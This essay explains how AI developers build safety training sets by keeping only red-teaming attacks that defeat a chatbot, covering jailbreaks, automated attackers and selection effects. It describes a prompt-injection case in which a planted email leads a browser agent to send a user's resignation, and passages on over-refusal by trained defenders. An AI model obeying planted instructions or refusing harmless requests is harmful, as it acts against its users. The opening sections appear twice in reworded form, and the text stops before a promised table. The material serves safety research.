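# Filtering safety training data by which attacks currently succeed

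## What it means to keep only the attacks that succeed

Companies that build chatbots train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Before release and long after it, developers also attack their own chatbots to find harmful requests that the chatbots fail to refuse, a practice called red teaming. This produces many attacks, some of which succeed, and many developers build their next safety training set from the successful ones.

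In a hypothetical case, a developer tries 1,000 attacks on a chatbot. A judge reads each attack and the chatbot's answer, and marks 139 of the attacks as successes. The developer discards the other 861, pairs each of the 139 with a safe reply, and adds the pairs to the next training set.

The *target model* is the chatbot under attack. The *success filter* is the rule that an attack is kept only if it made the target model fail. A *later model* is any model that trains on the kept data, whether an update of the same chatbot or a different one. The *judge* may be a person, a program or another language model. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, here 13.9%.

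*Safety fine-tuning* is extra training that teaches a model with general language skills to behave safely. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes OpenAI's automated attacker, explains that this training takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates complete demonstrations, so somebody or something must supply the safe replies. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only the malicious prompt, produces its own replies, and gets a reward for the safe ones. Both forms can use attacks selected by a success filter.

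Two kinds of attack come up throughout this subject. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. A *prompt injection* is text that overrides instructions the model should follow. A user can type it directly, or an attacker can plant it in a web page, email or file that the model will read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on a browser agent, a model that clicks and types on a user's behalf. The user had asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

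*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system close to the invented case. Three automated methods attack the target model, using a large pool of harmful requests. GPT-4o then scores each answer from 1 to 5, and only attacks that earn a 5 go into the training data. An attack counts as a failure even if it scores a 4, which means that the answer contained explicitly prohibited content but didn't directly fulfill the request. After training, the updated model becomes the next target if it got safer without losing much of its usefulness.

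Other researchers define success differently. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) treats harmfulness as not directly observable and attack success as one way to measure it, and cites earlier work that found no consensus on how to judge success. Researchers also differ in what they count. ReSI scores one answer per request for most of its tests, but for one multi-turn attack method it takes the highest score over a sequence of up to ten attack plans. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count a scenario as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds. This makes a large difference, since ten independent attempts with a 13.9% chance of success each would break a scenario about 78% of the time. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparing rates that aren't comparable.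 A success rate, or a dataset filtered by success, therefore means little unless readers know how success was judged and how many tries were allowed.

### Where the filter acts

Filtering is simplest on a finished dataset. Researchers collect examples, run a model over them and delete the ones it gets right. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) lists several language datasets made this way or nearly so, going back to 2016. The people who wrote the examples never saw the model, so the filter only selects from what they would have written anyway. Researchers can restore the deleted examples if they saved them.

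In adversarial data collection, filtering begins while people are writing. A person writes an example, sees at once whether the target model fails on it, and adjusts the next attempt. In standard collection, people write without interacting with a model. Projects often strengthen the filter by paying bonuses for successful attacks. Kaushik and colleagues paid 75 cents for a set of five questions and a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled the model, so workers who fooled it every time doubled their pay. Some projects accept only successful attacks. Kaushik and colleagues also recorded the failed attempts, which makes it possible to separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the examples that succeeded.

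Training an automated attacker also filters the attacks it writes. OpenAI's GPT-Red is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to break other models. In each training episode, it gets a goal and a place to insert text, tries out attacks on a defending model, and submits one. The intermediate tries are discarded. A submitted attack earns a reward if it is valid and works, and earns nothing if it breaks the rules of the exercise. Over many episodes, styles of attack that fail become rarer in GPT-Red's output, so a developer who kept every submitted attack, including the failures, would still have a filtered collection.

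### From offensive messages to language models

The practice has its roots in computer security. In 2016 Ruef and colleagues described a programming contest called "build it, break it, fix it", which combined writing secure software with finding its faults. A year later Ettinger and colleagues applied the builder-and-breaker approach to language processing. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, replaced the expert breakers with paid crowdworkers and ran several rounds, each of which consisted of collecting attacks, retraining the target model and attacking it again.

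Their target was a classifier, built on Google's language model BERT, that labels messages as offensive or safe. They trained it on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers had to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe, and they had two tries to earn each of five points. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest retrained one. Each round ended with 1,000 successful messages. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without having to get past a classifier.

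The first classifier was easy to fool, and workers averaged 4.56 points out of 5. They averaged 2.56 in the second round and 1.6 in the third. The share of submitted messages that passed the filter fell from 74% in the first round to 18% in the third.

The surviving messages contained less profanity than ordinary offensive ones, and more figurative language and negation. Swear words from a standard list appeared in 18.2% of the messages from standard collection, 2.6% of those from the first adversarial round and 1.2% of those from the third. When annotators compared 100 messages of each kind, figurative language appeared in 11% of the standard messages and 19% of the adversarial ones, and negation in 12% and 23%. Bullying fell from 60% of the standard sample to 28% of the adversarial one, while attacks on protected groups rose from 16% to 25%. These samples are small, but the difference in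 bullying is too large to attribute to chance.

Dinan and colleagues then trained classifiers on each kind of data and scored them by F1. This measure runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) with recall (the share of offensive messages that get flagged).

| Classifier's training data | F1 on adversarial messages | F1 on standard messages | F1 on Wikipedia comments |
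|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 0.0 | 68.1 | 83.3 |
| Plus three rounds of standard collection | 41.8 | 88.0 | 82.1 |
| Plus three rounds of adversarial collection | 67.6 | 83.7 | 78.0 |

Training on the successful attacks gave by far the best defence against attacks of that kind, but it did worse on both ordinary tests than training on the same amount of ordinary data. The zero in the first row doesn't measure quality, because every adversarial message was included because the original classifier had missed it.

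Dinan and colleagues ended by suggesting the same strategy for models that generate text. *Adversarial NLI* (2020) applied it over three rounds to the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, and by 2022 Perez and colleagues were using one language model to attack another. In *MART* (2023), Ge, Zhou and colleagues at Meta combined automated attacks and safety training in a repeated loop. They trained the attacking model on successful attacks, and the target model on prompts where its own reply had passed thresholds for both safety and helpfulness. After four rounds, the target model's rate of unsafe replies had fallen by up to 84.7%. A developer can therefore use successful attacks to find better ones without training the target model only on those successes.

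OpenAI's training of its browser agent is closer to the success filter. The company says it trains the agent against its best automated attacker while "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail". Prioritising those attacks is less strict than discarding all the others, and the post doesn't give the proportion of each.

### A hard test and a broad training set

A filter that suits a test can harm a training set. A test is meant to tell models apart, and one on which every model scores 98% does that badly. Removing the easy items makes room for ones that separate strong models from weak ones. The main mistake to avoid is reading much into the target model's own score, as the zero in Dinan and colleagues' results shows.

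Training data have a different purpose, which is to teach a model the full range of cases, including ordinary ones and those near the border between harmful and harmless. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) start from the premise that training sets should contain diverse examples covering many phenomena. They note that researchers had used adversarial collection mainly to build evaluation sets, and raise the concern that it could push writers towards a narrow range of unusual examples.

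The offensive-language classifiers show how balance can be lost. On Wikipedia comments, three rounds of adversarial data raised recall from 81.5% to 86.1% but cut precision from 85.3% to 71.4%, so the classifier caught somewhat more offensive comments and raised many more false alarms. Three rounds of standard data left both figures at about 82%. Some of this gap may come from tuning, because Dinan and colleagues set each classifier's decision threshold using the same kind of data it was trained on. The corresponding fault in a chatbot is over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

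Developers of current systems know about this. ReSI can pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar form, and it rejects an update if the share of harmless requests the model fully answers falls more than three percentage points below the starting level. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI went further. They measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked over repeated trials, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and saved the stronger half for testing. This is nearly the opposite of training directly on the most successful attacks, and it lets them check whether defence against weaker attacks carries over to stronger ones.

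### The case for filtering

Despite these risks, developers might filter partly to save money and time. Ge and colleagues write that a typical red-teaming effort needs dozens to hundreds of annotators writing prompts and replies over many iterations. Kaushik and colleagues spent about $50,000 and seven months gathering some 150,000 questions with answers. But a success filter saves only some of the work, because a judge still has to read all 1,000 attacks to find the 139 that succeed. The developer saves on later work, such as writing safe replies, double-checking them and training on them. The saving is smaller still if a language model does that work too.

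A better argument is that a model learns little from examples it already handles. In a simplified case where the model can only refuse or comply, let *p* be the probability that it refuses. Supervised training reduces the loss −ln *p*, and the push on the model's preference for refusing is proportional to 1 − *p*. That factor is 0.01 for an attack the model already refuses 99% of the time and 0.95, or 95 times as large, for one it refuses 5% of the time. A developer with a fixed training budget has good reason to spend it on the second attack.

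ReSI uses a reinforcement learning method that compares several replies to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. If all the replies earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Zheng and colleagues therefore sample eight replies per prompt, give each a reward of 0 or 1, and keep the prompt only if the total is strictly between 0 and 8. This removes attacks that the model always resists, but also attacks that always work, which a success filter would rank first. So selecting prompts the model can learn from is not the same as selecting prompts it fails on.

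Examples the model already gets right can still be useful, because they can preserve existing behaviour while training changes other things. This is why ReSI's recipes can include replay data from earlier safety training and ordinary tasks. The argument from learning supports giving failures more weight, but it does not justify discarding everything else.

Real attackers, like an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, try things, see what works and do more of it. OpenAI gives this resemblance as one reason for training its attacker that way. If an attack works today on a product with millions of users, somebody else may find it tomorrow, so fixing the weakness is urgent even if that unbalances a dataset. I think this argument is strongest for quick repairs to a deployed model. It is a weaker reason to build a lasting training set the same way, because the next attackers will be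 probing a later model, which may have different weaknesses.

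## What it means to keep only the attacks that succeed

Companies train their chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Before release and long after it, developers also attack their own chatbots to find harmful requests that the chatbots still answer, a practice they call red teaming. This produces many attacks, and developers often build their next safety training set from the ones that worked.

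In an invented example, a developer tries 1,000 attacks on a chatbot. A judge reads each attack and the chatbot's answer, and marks 139 of the attacks as successes. The developer discards the other 861, pairs each of the 139 with a safe reply, and adds those pairs to the next training set.

The *target model* is the chatbot under attack. The *success filter* is the rule that the developer keeps an attack only if it made the target model fail. A *later model* is any model that trains on the kept data, either an update of the same chatbot or a different one. The *judge* may be a person, a program or another language model. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, in this case 13.9%.

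*Safety fine-tuning* is extra training that teaches a model with general language skills to behave safely. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on OpenAI's automated attacker, describes its two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates complete demonstrations, so somebody or something must supply the safe replies. In reinforcement learning, the model receives only the malicious prompt, produces its own replies, and gets a reward for the safe ones. Attacks that pass a success filter can be used in either form.

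Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. A *prompt injection* is text that overrides instructions the model should follow. A user can type it directly, or an attacker can plant it in a web page, email or file that the model will read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a user who asked a browser agent, a model that clicks and types on a user's behalf, for an out-of-office reply. A planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

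*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system close to the invented case. Three automated methods attack the target model, using a large pool of harmful requests. GPT-4o then scores each answer from 1 to 5, and only attacks that earn a 5 go into the training data. An attack counts as a failure even if it earns a 4, which means the answer contained explicitly prohibited content but did not directly fulfill the request. After training, the updated model becomes the next target if it got safer without losing much usefulness.

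Other researchers use different criteria for success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) treats harmfulness as not directly observable and attack success as one way of measuring it, and cites earlier work that found no consensus on how to judge it. Researchers also differ in how they count attempts. Zheng and colleagues score one answer per request in most tests, but for one multi-turn attack method they take the highest score over a sequence of up to ten attack plans. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count a scenario as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds. These choices can change the success rate substantially. If each attempt had a 13.9% chance of success, ten independent attempts would break a scenario about 78% of the time. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer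 rest on apples-to-oranges comparisons of this kind. A success rate, or a dataset filtered by success, is hard to interpret without knowing how success was judged and how many tries were allowed.

### Where the filter acts

The simplest method is to filter a finished dataset. Researchers collect examples, run a model on them and delete the ones it gets right. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) lists several language datasets made this way or in a similar way, going back to 2016. The filter only selects from what the writers would have produced anyway, and anyone who saved the deleted examples can put them back.

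In adversarial data collection, filtering begins while people are writing the examples. A person writes an example, sees at once whether the target model fails on it, and adjusts the next attempt. In standard collection, people write without a model to test against. Bonuses can strengthen the effect. Kaushik and colleagues paid 75 cents for a set of five questions, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled the model, so a worker who fooled it every time earned double. Some projects accept only successful attacks. Kaushik's team also recorded the failed attempts, which makes it possible to separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the examples that succeeded.

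Training an automated attacker also filters the attacks, because it changes which ones the attacker writes. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-Red, a language model, to break other models. In each training episode, GPT-Red gets a goal and a place to insert text, tries out attacks on a defending model, and submits one. The procedure discards the intermediate tries. A submitted attack earns a reward if it is valid and works, and earns nothing if it breaks the rules of the exercise. Over many episodes, styles of attack that fail become rarer in GPT-Red's output. A developer who then kept every submitted attack, including the failures, would still have a filtered collection, because much of the selection had already happened during training.

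### From offensive messages to language models

The practice has its roots in computer security. In 2016 Ruef and colleagues described a programming contest called "build it, break it, fix it" that combined writing secure software with finding its faults. A year later Ettinger and colleagues brought the roles of builder and breaker to language processing. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) replaced the expert breakers with crowdworkers and repeated the cycle over several rounds. A round is one pass of collecting attacks, retraining the target model and attacking it again.

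The target was a classifier, a program that labels messages as offensive or safe. The researchers built it on BERT, a language model from Google, and trained it on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers had to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They could earn five points, with two tries for each. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest retrained one. Each round ended with 1,000 successful messages. For comparison, the researchers collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat.

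The first classifier was easy to fool, and workers averaged 4.56 points out of 5. They averaged 2.56 in the second round and 1.6 in the third. The share of submitted messages that got through the filter fell from 74% in the first round to 18% in the third.

The surviving messages differed from ordinary offensive ones. Swear words from a standard list appeared in 18.2% of the messages from standard collection, 2.6% of those from the first adversarial round and 1.2% of those from the third. When annotators compared 100 messages of each kind, figurative language rose from 11% to 19% and negation from 12% to 23%. The subject matter also changed, with bullying falling from 60% of the standard sample to 28% of the adversarial one and attacks on protected groups rising from 16% to 25%. The samples are small, but the gap on bullying is too wide to be due to chance.

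Dinan and colleagues then trained classifiers on each kind of data and scored them by F1. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) with recall (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags).

| Classifier's training data | F1 on adversarial messages | F1 on standard messages | F1 on Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 0.0 | 68.1 | 83.3 |
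| Plus three rounds of standard collection | 41.8 | 88.0 | 82.1 |
| Plus three rounds of adversarial collection | 67.6 | 83.7 | 78.0 |

Training on the successful attacks gave by far the best defence against similar attacks, but it did worse on both ordinary tests than training on the same amount of ordinary data. The zero in the first row doesn't measure quality, since every adversarial message was chosen because the original classifier had missed it.

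The paper closed by suggesting the same strategy for models that generate text, and others soon adopted the idea. Adversarial NLI, a dataset from 2020, applied it over three rounds to the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, and by 2022 Perez and colleagues were using one language model to attack another. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) at Meta combined automated attacks and safety training in a repeated loop, but they used the successful attacks to train the attacking model. They trained the target model instead on prompts it had answered well, with replies that passed thresholds for both safety and helpfulness. After four rounds, the target model's rate of unsafe replies had fallen by up to 84.7%.

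OpenAI's training of its browser agent comes closer to keeping only the attacks that succeed. It trains the agent against its best automated attacker while "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail". Prioritising these attacks is less strict than discarding all the others, and OpenAI doesn't give the proportions.

### A hard test and a broad training set

A filter that suits a test can harm a training set. A test is meant to tell models apart, which it does badly if every model scores 98%. Removing the easy items makes room for ones that separate strong models from weak ones. The main risk is reading too much into the target model's own score, as the zero for the original offensive-language classifier shows.

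A model learns from its training data what the full range of cases looks like, including ordinary cases and those on the border between harmful and harmless. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, start from the premise that training sets should contain diverse examples spanning many phenomena. They note that researchers had used adversarial collection especially to build evaluation sets, and raise the concern that this method could push writers towards a narrow range of unusual examples.

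The offensive-language classifiers show how a loss of balance can affect performance. On Wikipedia comments, three rounds of adversarial data raised recall from 82% to 86% and cut precision from 85% to 71%, so the classifier caught somewhat more offensive comments but raised many more false alarms. After three rounds of standard data, recall and precision were both about 82%. Some of this gap may come from tuning, because Dinan and colleagues set each classifier's decision threshold on validation data of the same kind as its training data. The corresponding fault in a chatbot is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

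Developers of current systems guard against this. ReSI can pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar form. Zheng and colleagues also reject an update if the share of harmless requests that the model fully answers falls more than three percentage points below its starting level. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues measured how often GPT-Red's prompt injections worked over repeated trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and saved the stronger half for testing. This is nearly the opposite of training on the most successful attacks, and it lets them check whether defence against weaker attacks carries over to stronger ones.

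### The case for filtering

Developers still have good reasons to filter, including cost. Ge and colleagues write that a typical red-teaming effort needs dozens to hundreds of annotators producing prompts and replies over many iterations. Kaushik and colleagues spent about $50,000 and seven months gathering some 150,000 questions with answers. A success filter saves only part of this effort, because a judge still has to read all 1,000 attacks to find the 139 that succeed. The filter reduces the later work, such as writing safe replies, double-checking them and training on them. It saves even less when a language model writes and checks the replies.

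A better argument is that a model learns little from examples it already handles. Suppose the model can only refuse or comply, and let *p* be the probability that it refuses. Supervised training reduces the loss −ln *p*, which pushes the model toward refusing with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*. That value is 0.01 for an attack the model already refuses 99% of the time and 0.95 for one it refuses 5% of the time, so the push is 95 times as strong for the second attack. A developer with a fixed training budget would sensibly train on that one.

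ReSI uses a reinforcement learning method that compares several replies to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. If all the replies earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the prompt. Zheng and colleagues therefore sample eight replies per prompt, give each a reward of 0 or 1, and keep the prompt only if the total is from 1 to 7. This rule keeps the prompts the model can learn from, so it removes both the attacks that the model always resists and the attacks that always work. A filter that keeps whatever the model fails on would also remove the first group, but it would keep the second, which contains the most effective attacks.

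Examples that the model already gets right can also help preserve existing behaviour while training changes other things, which is why ReSI's recipes can include replay data from earlier safety training and ordinary tasks. The argument from learning supports giving failures more weight, but it doesn't justify discarding all the other examples.

Real attackers also try things, see what works and do more of it, and OpenAI gives this resemblance as one reason for training its attacker by reinforcement learning. If an attack works on a deployed product today, somebody else may find it tomorrow, so fixing the weakness is urgent regardless of how that affects the balance of a dataset. This is probably the strongest argument for quick repairs. It is a weaker argument for building a lasting training set the same way, because future attackers will be probing a later model, which may have different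 weaknesses.

ReSI's results are encouraging on that point. Across four models, a multi-turn attack method that supplied none of the training attacks succeeded 86% of the time before the updates and 31% afterwards. But the updates also resulted from a search over training methods and data mixtures, and Zheng and colleagues did not train a comparison model on all the attacks, including the failed ones. The drop is therefore evidence for the procedure as a whole, and it is unknown how much of the drop came from the filter.

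## How the filter changes the mix of training examples

A short formula describes what a success filter does to a set of attacks. Call everything the developer tries the pool. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of the pool made up of attack *x*, and let *e*(*x*) be the chance that *x* defeats the target model on a single try. An attack enters the training set only if the developer tries it and it works, and the chance of both is *p*(*x*)*e*(*x*). The sum of these products over all attacks is E[*e*], the average success rate of the pool. Dividing by that sum gives the expected share of each attack in the kept set:

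*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*e*(*x*) / E[*e*]

Filtering raises an attack's share of the training examples if the attack works more often than the average attack in the pool, and lowers it if the attack works less often. The formula has no term for how much harm an attack would do or how often real attackers would try it.

In the invented example, 139 of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Suppose the pool contained four families of attack, and every attack within a family had the same success rate.

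| Family | Attacks in the pool | Success rate | Expected number kept | Share of the pool | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 1% | 4 | 40% | 3% |
| B | 300 | 5% | 15 | 30% | 11% |
| C | 200 | 30% | 60 | 20% | 43% |
| D | 100 | 60% | 60 | 10% | 43% |

Family A, the largest in the pool, almost disappears from the training set, while family D's share more than quadruples. Family A could still matter a great deal after release, because if users tried such attacks a million times, about 10,000 would work.

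The mix of attacks affects what a model learns from them. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a defending model on attacks written by another language model, which had learned to write them by trial and error, without seeing existing jailbreaks. They repeated the training with attacks from PAIR, an established automated method. They tested both defenders against five attack methods, using a combined score for whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The mean score fell by 43.2% for the first defender and by 28.6% for the one trained on PAIR's attacks. The PAIR-trained defender resisted PAIR well but the other methods much less.

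### What the target model already handles

If *e*(*x*) is zero, then *q*(*x*) is zero too, however many copies of the attack the pool contains. For example, if the target model refuses an undisguised harmful request every time, the filter removes every example of it, although refusing such requests is the most basic behavior safety training is meant to teach.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected that building a dataset from one model's failures "can systematically eliminate coverage of linguistic phenomena or skills" that the task requires but the model has already mastered. They called this mode-seeking as opposed to mass-covering, meaning that the filtered data concentrate on a few peaks of the original distribution and leave out the rest.

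Keeping only the attacks that succeed against the current model removes the ones it already resists. In a test, this gap creates a perverse incentive, because a new model can beat the old one by making different mistakes, even if it makes just as many. The test contains no items that would expose the new mistakes. In a training set, the damage depends on which model trains on it. An update of the current model already knows how to resist the removed attacks and only has to retain that skill, but a different later model may never have had it and won't learn it from the filtered data.

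The gap tends to widen as target models improve. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 language models, one at a time, to filter four test sets. They deleted an example if simple classifiers built on a model's internal representations usually labeled it correctly. In most cases the first pass deleted more than half of the examples, and stronger models tended to delete more in that pass. Stronger models also left fewer examples at the end on the two multiple-choice datasets, but the two inference datasets showed no such trend.

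One reply to Bowman and Dahl is that people who keep trying to beat an improving model will have to invent new kinds of example. Wallace and colleagues tested this on natural language inference (NLI), the same task as in Adversarial NLI. They ran 20 rounds of adversarial collection, updating the target model after each. In samples of equal size, the resulting data contained 25,600 distinct word pairs, against 23,300 in data from people who weren't trying to fool a model, and the examples resembled one another less. But an example stayed in the set if other workers agreed on its label, whether or not it had fooled the model. The experiment therefore shows that updating the target model can make the pool more varied, but unlike the work of Kaushik and colleagues, it can't measure what is lost when the developer then discards the examples that failed to fool the model.

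Many attacks that fail in testing have a success rate above zero. Each attack in family A succeeds 1% of the time, but trying each one once eliminates about 396 of the 400. A family of 50 attacks with the same success rate would be eliminated entirely about 61% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that a model could refuse a request once and answer it harmfully when the same request was repeated. With enough repetition, every request appeared to succeed when the check only looked for phrases of refusal, and 50% did when a language model judged the content. The paper leaves open how many of the extra successes are real and how many are incoherent answers that the judge mistook for successes.

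Mathematics problems give a cleaner measurement because a program can check the answers. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) examined a published rule for finding problems that a model fails to learn. The rule discarded 218 problems, each because at least one of five training runs had recorded no correct answer to it. A single model given 128 tries at each of these problems solved 116 of them at least once.

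Developers can fill part of the gap by putting back attacks that the target model resists. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained their defender on about 800 rewritten requests that had defeated the base model and about 800 plain harmful requests that it already refused. They left harmless requests out of the reinforcement learning stage, reasoning that the model already answered them well, and added ordinary ones in a later supervised training stage.

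The finished model refused none of 100 ordinary requests. But it complied with only 44.4% of the 250 XSTest prompts that look harmful but are safe, and with only 8% of those set in games or fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the attacks, many of which used fictional framings. The model apparently learned too little from the ordinary requests in its training data to recognize which fictional requests were harmless.

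### Why weighting does not repair the data

The standard correction for uneven sampling in surveys gives more weight to people who were less likely to enter the sample. The same correction for a success filter gives each kept attack a weight of 1/*e*(*x*). Each kept attack from family A then counts 100 times, each from B 20 times, each from C 3.3 times and each from D 1.7 times. On average, the weighted totals are 400, 300, 200 and 100, as in the original pool.

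This weighting cannot restore an attack with a success rate of zero, because no example survives to be weighted. When only a few examples survive, the correction is noisy. The number kept from family A averages 4, with a standard deviation of 2, so its reconstructed size will often be as low as 200 or as high as 600. The equivalent range for family D is about 92 to 108. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 21, so the 139 weighted attacks provide roughly as much information about the pool as 21 attacks drawn from it at random. The four survivors from family A hold 40% of the total weight, so a judge's error on one of them would affect a tenth of the training signal.

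The developer also has to know *e*(*x*). If each attack gets one try, every attack that passes the filter has an observed success rate of 100%, so all the weights equal 1 and the correction changes nothing. To get a more useful estimate, the developer must either repeat the attacks or sort them into families and use each family's average success rate.

Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, describe the same issue in training on mathematics problems. Giving a hard problem more weight doesn't help if a model fails all of its few tries at it, because the estimated success rate is zero and there is no learning signal to multiply. One model they tested solved 26.5% of a set of problems on a single try, and 81.3% at least once in 256 tries. They therefore give the model more tries at hard problems instead of reweighting the results of a few.

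An easier option, for a developer who plans ahead, is to keep a random sample of the failed attacks. Suppose the developer keeps all 139 successes and one in ten of the 861 failures, and counts each of those failures ten times. The weights are then exact without estimating any success rates, and every attack has some chance of entering the set. Adding these 86 examples raises the effective sample size from about 21 to about 114, an increase that no weighting scheme can achieve if the developer has deleted the failures.

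### Successes that were partly luck

The filter records all 139 kept attacks as successes. If the developer tries them again on the unchanged model, most will fail. The 60 attacks from family D should produce about 36 successes, the 60 from family C about 18, and the 19 from families A and B less than one in total. That makes about 55 successes out of 139, or 39%.

In general, the expected success rate on a retry is the average of *e* over the kept set, which is E[*e*²]/E[*e*], or equivalently E[*e*] plus the variance of *e* divided by E[*e*]. In the worked pool, that is 13.9% plus 25.5%, or about 39%. If every attack had the same success rate, the variance would be zero, and the kept attacks would do no better on a retry than the discarded ones. The drop in the kept attacks' success rate between the first try and the retry is an example of regression to the mean, in which a group selected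 for high scores on a noisy measurement tends to score closer to the average next time.

This can make safety training look effective when it did nothing. Only 39% of the 139 attacks would work again on the untrained model. A developer who retries them only after training could see the same result and wrongly credit the training with blocking the other 61%. For a fair comparison, the developer would retry the attacks on the untrained model too, or use fresh attacks on both models.

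The discarded attacks also deserve another look. Each is less likely to succeed on a retry than a kept attack, at just under 10% on average, but if the whole pool were retried, the 861 discarded attacks would produce about 84 successes and the kept set 55. The discarded attacks would therefore account for about three-fifths of the total.

Some of this randomness comes from the judge, but *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that most of it came from the attack. The researchers ran an automated attack search on the same undefended model three times with different random seeds and compared which requests it broke. The average correlation between runs was 0.62. When they graded the same answers twice, the correlation was 0.93. Each search can find different attacks, so the 0.62 figure doesn't directly measure how often one fixed attack would work again.

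*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes admitting an attack to a dataset only if it works on all *k* tries. This removes many lucky successes, but it also leaves even more of the pool out of the training data and favors attacks with high success rates more strongly, since the chance of passing is now *e*(*x*) raised to the power *k*. With two tries, about 55 attacks from the worked pool pass. Family D makes up 66% of them, and family A less than 0.1%. The kept attacks would still work only 49% of the time on a third try.

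### The filter inside reinforcement learning

A developer who deletes nothing may still end up training on a filtered set. Reinforcement learning that compares replies to the same prompt, as ReSI's does, gains nothing from a prompt when all the replies get the same score. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method of this kind, the model writes a group of *G* replies to each prompt. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Replies with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every reply earns the same reward, every advantage is zero.

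Suppose a safe reply earns 1 and an unsafe one earns 0, and an attack works with probability *e* on each reply. The group is useless if all *G* replies are unsafe, which has probability *e*^*G*, or if all are safe, which has probability (1 − *e*)^*G*. The chance that the prompt is useful is therefore

1 − *e*^*G* − (1 − *e*)^*G*

With groups of eight, an attack that works 2% of the time is useful in about 15% of groups, and one that works half the time is useful in 99%. The formula is symmetric, so an attack that works 98% of the time is also useful in about 15% of groups.

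In *ThinkPrior*, Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) derive the same expression for mathematics problems and prove that every mixed group carries the same total signal, measured by the sum of its squared advantages. A group with one safe reply in eight has the same total as an evenly split one, but most of it comes from the safe reply, which has an advantage of about 2.5, compared with −0.35 for each of the others. The success rate therefore determines how often a prompt contributes, but not the size of its contribution.

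Markasserithodi and colleagues had requests at both ends of this curve. Their base model refused nearly all the plain harmful requests and complied with nearly all the rewritten ones, so most groups had little variation in reward. Even so, reinforcement learning raised the refusal rate on the rewritten requests from 0% to 48%. Presumably the true initial rate was slightly above zero, and the occasional safe reply was enough for learning to start. The researchers then sampled many replies to each attack and used the best refusals for supervised training. Where the model had produced no refusal, another language model wrote one.

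A pool of weak attacks causes the opposite problem. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained an attacking model and a defending model in alternation. Some runs started with an attacker that had already practiced, and others with an untrained one. The untrained attacker's attacks mostly failed, so the defender's rewards varied little and gave it little to learn from. Defenders from those runs gave harmful answers to 7.1% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test, compared with 4.9% for the others. On a set of harder jailbreaks, the rates were 32.1% and 21.8%, but that difference may be noise, because each condition had only three runs and one had a standard deviation of 16.9 points.

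Some developers keep the success rate up by writing new attacks during training. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), an attacking model tests candidate messages against the current version of the defender to find ones likely to earn the defender a low reward. The attacker is not trained, but its attacks become harder over time because it gets feedback from a defender that keeps improving. The defender also improved against attacks held out of training. Attacks written this way target the defender's current weaknesses, while the success rates recorded for a saved dataset become outdated as training changes the model.

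### Selecting by measured success rate

A pass-or-fail filter records only whether each attack succeeded. A developer who tries each attack several times can estimate its success rate and keep only the attacks whose rates fall within a chosen range. The table applies several such rules to the example pool.

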